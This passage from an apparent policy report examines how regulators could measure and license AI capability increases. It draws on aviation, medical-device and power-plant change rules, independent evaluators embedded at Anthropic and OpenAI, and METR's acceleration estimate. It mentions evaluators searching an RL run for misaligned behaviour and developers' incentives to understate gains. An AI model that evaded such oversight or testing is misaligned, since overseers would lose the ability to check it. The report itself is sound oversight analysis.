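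FDA's approach would transfer badly to a new flagship model. FDA advises makers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A general chatbot's intended use is too broad to check changes against. Its developer also can't describe a change in advance if it doesn't know what a large training run will add. The alarm example depends on the maker wanting to advertise the new ability, but a developer won't advertise that its chatbot can now design a toxin. An AI rule would therefore have to cover abilities that testers find as well as those the developer claims.

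### Minor and major changes to aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Its regulations class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. A manufacturer can make minor changes under a method the FAA has accepted, without first submitting data on each one. For a major change, it must show that the aircraft still meets the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole aircraft, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

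Aviation rules classify a design change by its effect on the aircraft, so no type of change is automatically exempt. Replacing a bracket, for example, is minor if it makes no real difference to the aircraft and major if it weakens the wing. A similar AI rule would consider only how a change affects the model, regardless of whether the developer used fine-tuning or pretraining. That would close many loopholes. But an engineer can usually calculate how a new bracket will affect a wing before anyone builds it, while an AI developer normally has to train the model before testing it.

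Under a separate regulation, a changed aircraft must by default meet the current version of the safety rules. The manufacturer may use an older version if the change isn't significant, if it doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the current rule would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA must judge significance in the context of all earlier relevant changes to the design, so the regulation as written already covers cumulative change.

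Serious failures can still happen, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the plane in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate first issued in 1967, and allowed some parts to meet older rules, including the rules on crew warnings. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings from it triggered the software in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

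The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended judging every change by its effect on the whole aircraft. Investigators for the House transportation committee found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that recorded a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An AI developer that calls a large training run "RLHF" would be doing something similar.

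Dependence on one sensor and Boeing's optimistic assumptions about how quickly pilots would react would have been dangerous even in a new design, so the old certificate alone does not explain the crashes. There is also a good argument for amending old certificates, because a design that has flown safely for decades has a safety record that a new one lacks.

The clearest lesson for AI is to test the whole product. A developer might add a tool in March, fine-tune the model in April and double its thinking time in May, and find each change harmless when tested separately. The three together could still do something that none could do alone. The 1967 certificate is a less direct guide to baselines. An old baseline makes a rule more lenient when it decides which safety standards apply, as it did there, but stricter when the rule adds up gains since the baseline, as the illustrative AI clause does.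 In 2030, an AI law could safely measure gains against a 2026 model, but it should not let the developer measure them with 2026 tests.

### Agreed measures

| | Power plants | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change that escapes review | Routine maintenance, judged on five factors | One with no significant effect on safety, or one in an approved plan | One with no appreciable effect on airworthiness |
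| Point of comparison | Emissions in a representative earlier period | The version that FDA cleared or approved | The certified design and its earlier changes |
| Main measure | Tons of each pollutant | Accuracy at a stated medical task | Strength, reliability and handling |
| Most useful idea for AI | Legally binding limits behind any low estimate | Advance approval of narrow updates | Tests of the whole product |

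In all three fields, regulators and companies mostly agree on what to measure. Instruments can measure the sulphur dioxide in a chimney, and the reading doesn't depend on who owns the plant. Aircraft structures generally have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and under FAA guidance a catastrophic failure is acceptably unlikely if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators and companies can both observe whether a patient monitor sounds the alarm when a patient is unstable.

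General AI capability has no comparable unit. The leading measures even give different years for when progress sped up, and a benchmark can become too easy to be useful within months. An AI regulator would face the Port Washington arguments about baselines and future use, and would also have to choose a unit. Little evidence links a given rise in a general score to a given amount of harm, whereas doctors have studied the effects of air pollution for decades and investigators examine every major air crash.

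Tests for specific hazards are more promising than tests of general capability. They can measure whether a model can break into a particular simulated network, or how many more novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with its help. These measures are closer to the accuracy of a medical device than to general intelligence. The tests still need work, but a regulator could write a change control plan around them now, with a stated limit for each hazard. For general capability, a regulator could borrow procedures from older regulated fields, such as whole-product testing and a fixed point of comparison, but it would have to choose its own measure and expect to replace it.

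## Who would do the measuring, and what could they know?

A capability threshold is useful only if somebody can apply it before a newer model replaces the one being tested. Developers could measure their own models and report the results, licensed private bodies could verify them, or a government institute could run the tests. Developers know the most and can act the fastest, but they have the strongest reason to conclude that their models are below the threshold.

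### Self-reporting, private verification and government testing

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but if a law had set its threshold at two, Anthropic would have declared itself below the threshold using a figure that nobody outside the company could check.

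The figures developers already collect may also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Private verifiers are more independent, but few organisations have the necessary expertise. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and one member of its team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. A licensing law could reduce that pressure by letting the regulator assign verifiers to companies and by giving verifiers a legal right to see the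 records they need.

A government institute with its own legal powers would depend least on a developer's goodwill, and could use classified knowledge about weapons in its tests. It would need enough money to compete with developers for staff. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft House bill that would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

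### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

According to MeriTalk, Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced a bill on 29 August 2026 that would give CAISI a clearer view of how AI systems help build their successors. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced".

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST would assess trends in AI capabilities, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. NIST also makes agreements with developers to test models before deployment. Every new agreement of this kind would have to let NIST ask how far the developer had used AI to build the model. NIST could request, for example:

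- any measure of that use that the developer already keeps;
- an estimate of how much of it took place without human review;
- the method behind the estimate.

The test itself would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research on its own.

These answers could reveal a change that benchmark scores miss. Suppose a developer estimates that AI did 20 percent of the research for one model without human review, 45 percent for the next and 70 percent for the one after that. NIST would learn that human involvement was falling quickly, even if each model's scores had risen by the same amount. Comparing companies would be harder, because each could use its own measure.

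The bill doesn't require any developer to sign an agreement. Harrigan says it avoids "putting new mandates on American companies", Capitol Releases reports. The bill could even reduce testing, because NIST could no longer make an agreement without these terms, and a developer that wanted to keep its figures private could decline to sign.

The bill also contains no threshold, baseline or penalty. The questions concern a model that NIST is about to test before deployment, so they might never be asked about a model that the developer uses only internally. That is an awkward gap, because *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, warns that the labs' most advanced systems "are not always the ones the public sees".

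### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies let outside evaluators work on their premises, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

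OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise.

The published terms support that criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what it got. An oversight committee of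 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

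OpenAI's assessors mostly look for bad behaviour and weak safeguards, not increases in capability. METR, for instance, will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. To do this, it can sample the run's checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A regulator would need the same access to measure an increase in capability during training.

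### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

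METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8.

An outsider with only public models would have found a smaller change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The choice of analysis mattered even more, since other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

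Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is the least certain figure in the assessment, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the benchmarks mostly use tasks with answers a computer can check, and that developers train models on that kind of task. Higher scores therefore don't prove that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. This is a fair limit on the finding, and METR also considers the link to broader ability uncertain. The objection matters less for a rule about hacking or programming, where computers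 can often check real work too.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, because publishing better training methods could speed up the progress that a capability rule is meant to control. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. A law could require developers to give the regulator the complete version, much as OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's.

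A company that gives access voluntarily can also cut it back. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A regulator would need similar figures to enforce the cap on research compute in California's SB 27.

The estimate would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed a legal threshold of two, because its confidence interval includes two. The answer would depend on whether the regulator or the company had to prove its case. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research is also a doubling, but the company meets it if it only expects one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

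### Early signals for a rule that applies before training

A ban on training, or a licence for it, has to apply before the training starts, when there is no model yet for a benchmark to measure. Approval at release avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't stop a developer from using a much more capable model internally, and thieves could steal the weights while the developer waits for a decision.

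Careful measurement also takes time. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, long enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to release about four flagship models at their 2026 pace.

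Forecasts are the earliest signal. Anthropic showed forecasts of a future model's results to METR, so a regulator could ask for similar ones before a large training run begins. A developer might predict a gain of four points, with a 90 percent range from two to seven. Under a five-point threshold, that range would justify closer supervision but hardly a ban. The regulator could keep the predictions and compare them with the results. If a company gives each of ten runs a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and six cross it, its next forecast deserves little trust.

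Even honest forecasts can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A developer that could avoid a licence by predicting a small gain would also have a reason to underestimate what its research will achieve.

Compute plans are easier to check, because a company has to reserve chips and electricity well in advance. A regulator can use them to work out when a large run will start and roughly when to test the model, but not to predict gains from better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed it.

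Checkpoints are the most informative of these signals because they let evaluators test the model itself. Outside evaluators already have some experience with them, because OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before deployment since GPT-4. Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of reinforcement learning, and the model gains 1.5 points every two weeks. It will be 4.5 points above the baseline after six weeks and 6 points above after eight. If the threshold is five points, the regulator could require an examination at week six, before the model reaches it.

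Progress is rarely that smooth, and a checkpoint from pretraining may reveal little about what the model will do after reinforcement learning. The regulator should therefore ask for tests well below the threshold, perhaps at three points, and for more frequent tests when scores rise faster than the developer predicted.

A licence could use these signals in stages. The developer would need a compute plan and a forecast to start a large run, satisfactory checkpoints to continue it, and a full test to release the result. Nobody would have to know the final score in advance. However, chips may stand idle during an examination unless the developer saves the model and uses them for something else.

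Some capability increases will come from changes outside any large training run. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of single models at release for addressing risks from misalignment. The same approach would help catch internal models and gains from new agent software.

### The cost of each kind of error

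Any quick test will delay some harmless updates and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 updates are dangerous, and that a quick test flags 90 percent of the dangerous updates and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous updates, miss the tenth, and flag about 50 harmless ones. If each flagged update then needs a two-week full examination, the harmless ones will be delayed by about 100 weeks in total.

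Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let D be the cost of delaying a harmless update, M the cost of missing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the update is dangerous. The regulator should delay the update if the expected cost of missing it is greater:

p × M > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + M)

If a two-week delay costs $10 million and a missed jump costs $1 billion, the regulator should examine any update with more than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. About 15 percent of the flagged updates are dangerous (9 out of 59), so a flag is enough to justify an examination. It isn't enough to justify a ban that would cost the developer $1 billion, because the chance of danger would then have to be above 50 percent.

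Nobody can estimate M with much confidence, and for a biological weapon it could be far more than $1 billion. M also depends on how the developer releases the model. Because nobody can recall published weights, a regulator should accept more false alarms before a developer releases them. Delay can be dangerous too, for example if the update would help hospitals and banks defend themselves against attackers who already have good tools.

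### Keeping the benchmark list current

Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", and it lowered its confidence that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). A regulator with a fixed list of benchmarks would also find its tests becoming outdated.

If a statute referred only to "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" benchmarks, a developer could not tell which tests counted. American courts can strike down a law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and they usually demand more precision when the penalty is criminal. If the statute named the benchmarks, the legislature would have to amend it whenever one stopped being useful.

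The statute should set the criteria and the procedure, and an agency should publish a dated list of benchmarks twice a year, with a numerical threshold for each. The criteria could require that each benchmark have room above the best current score, an audit for leaked answers and faulty questions, and a stated link to a hazard or to general ability. A new list would apply only to training runs that began at least 90 days after its publication.

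The agency would also have to keep the threshold equally strict when it replaced a benchmark, which it could do by giving both tests to the same models. If models that scored 80 and 90 on the old benchmark score 35 and 52 on the new one, a ten-point gain on the old scale corresponds to 17 points on the new one. One pair of models could be misleading, so the agency should use as many as it can.

The agency could give developers fair notice without revealing the questions. It could publish a pool of 30 benchmarks, keep some of the questions secret, and choose ten benchmarks at random after training ends. Developers would know every threshold in advance but not which ten tests they would face, so they could not prepare for only those.

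Six months may be too long to wait if a new hazard appears, so the agency could add an emergency test at once. Until the next regular list, a high score on that test should lead only to further tests and a duty to notify. A developer would have to disclose a dangerous new ability immediately, but would not lose a model because of a threshold that didn't exist when training began.
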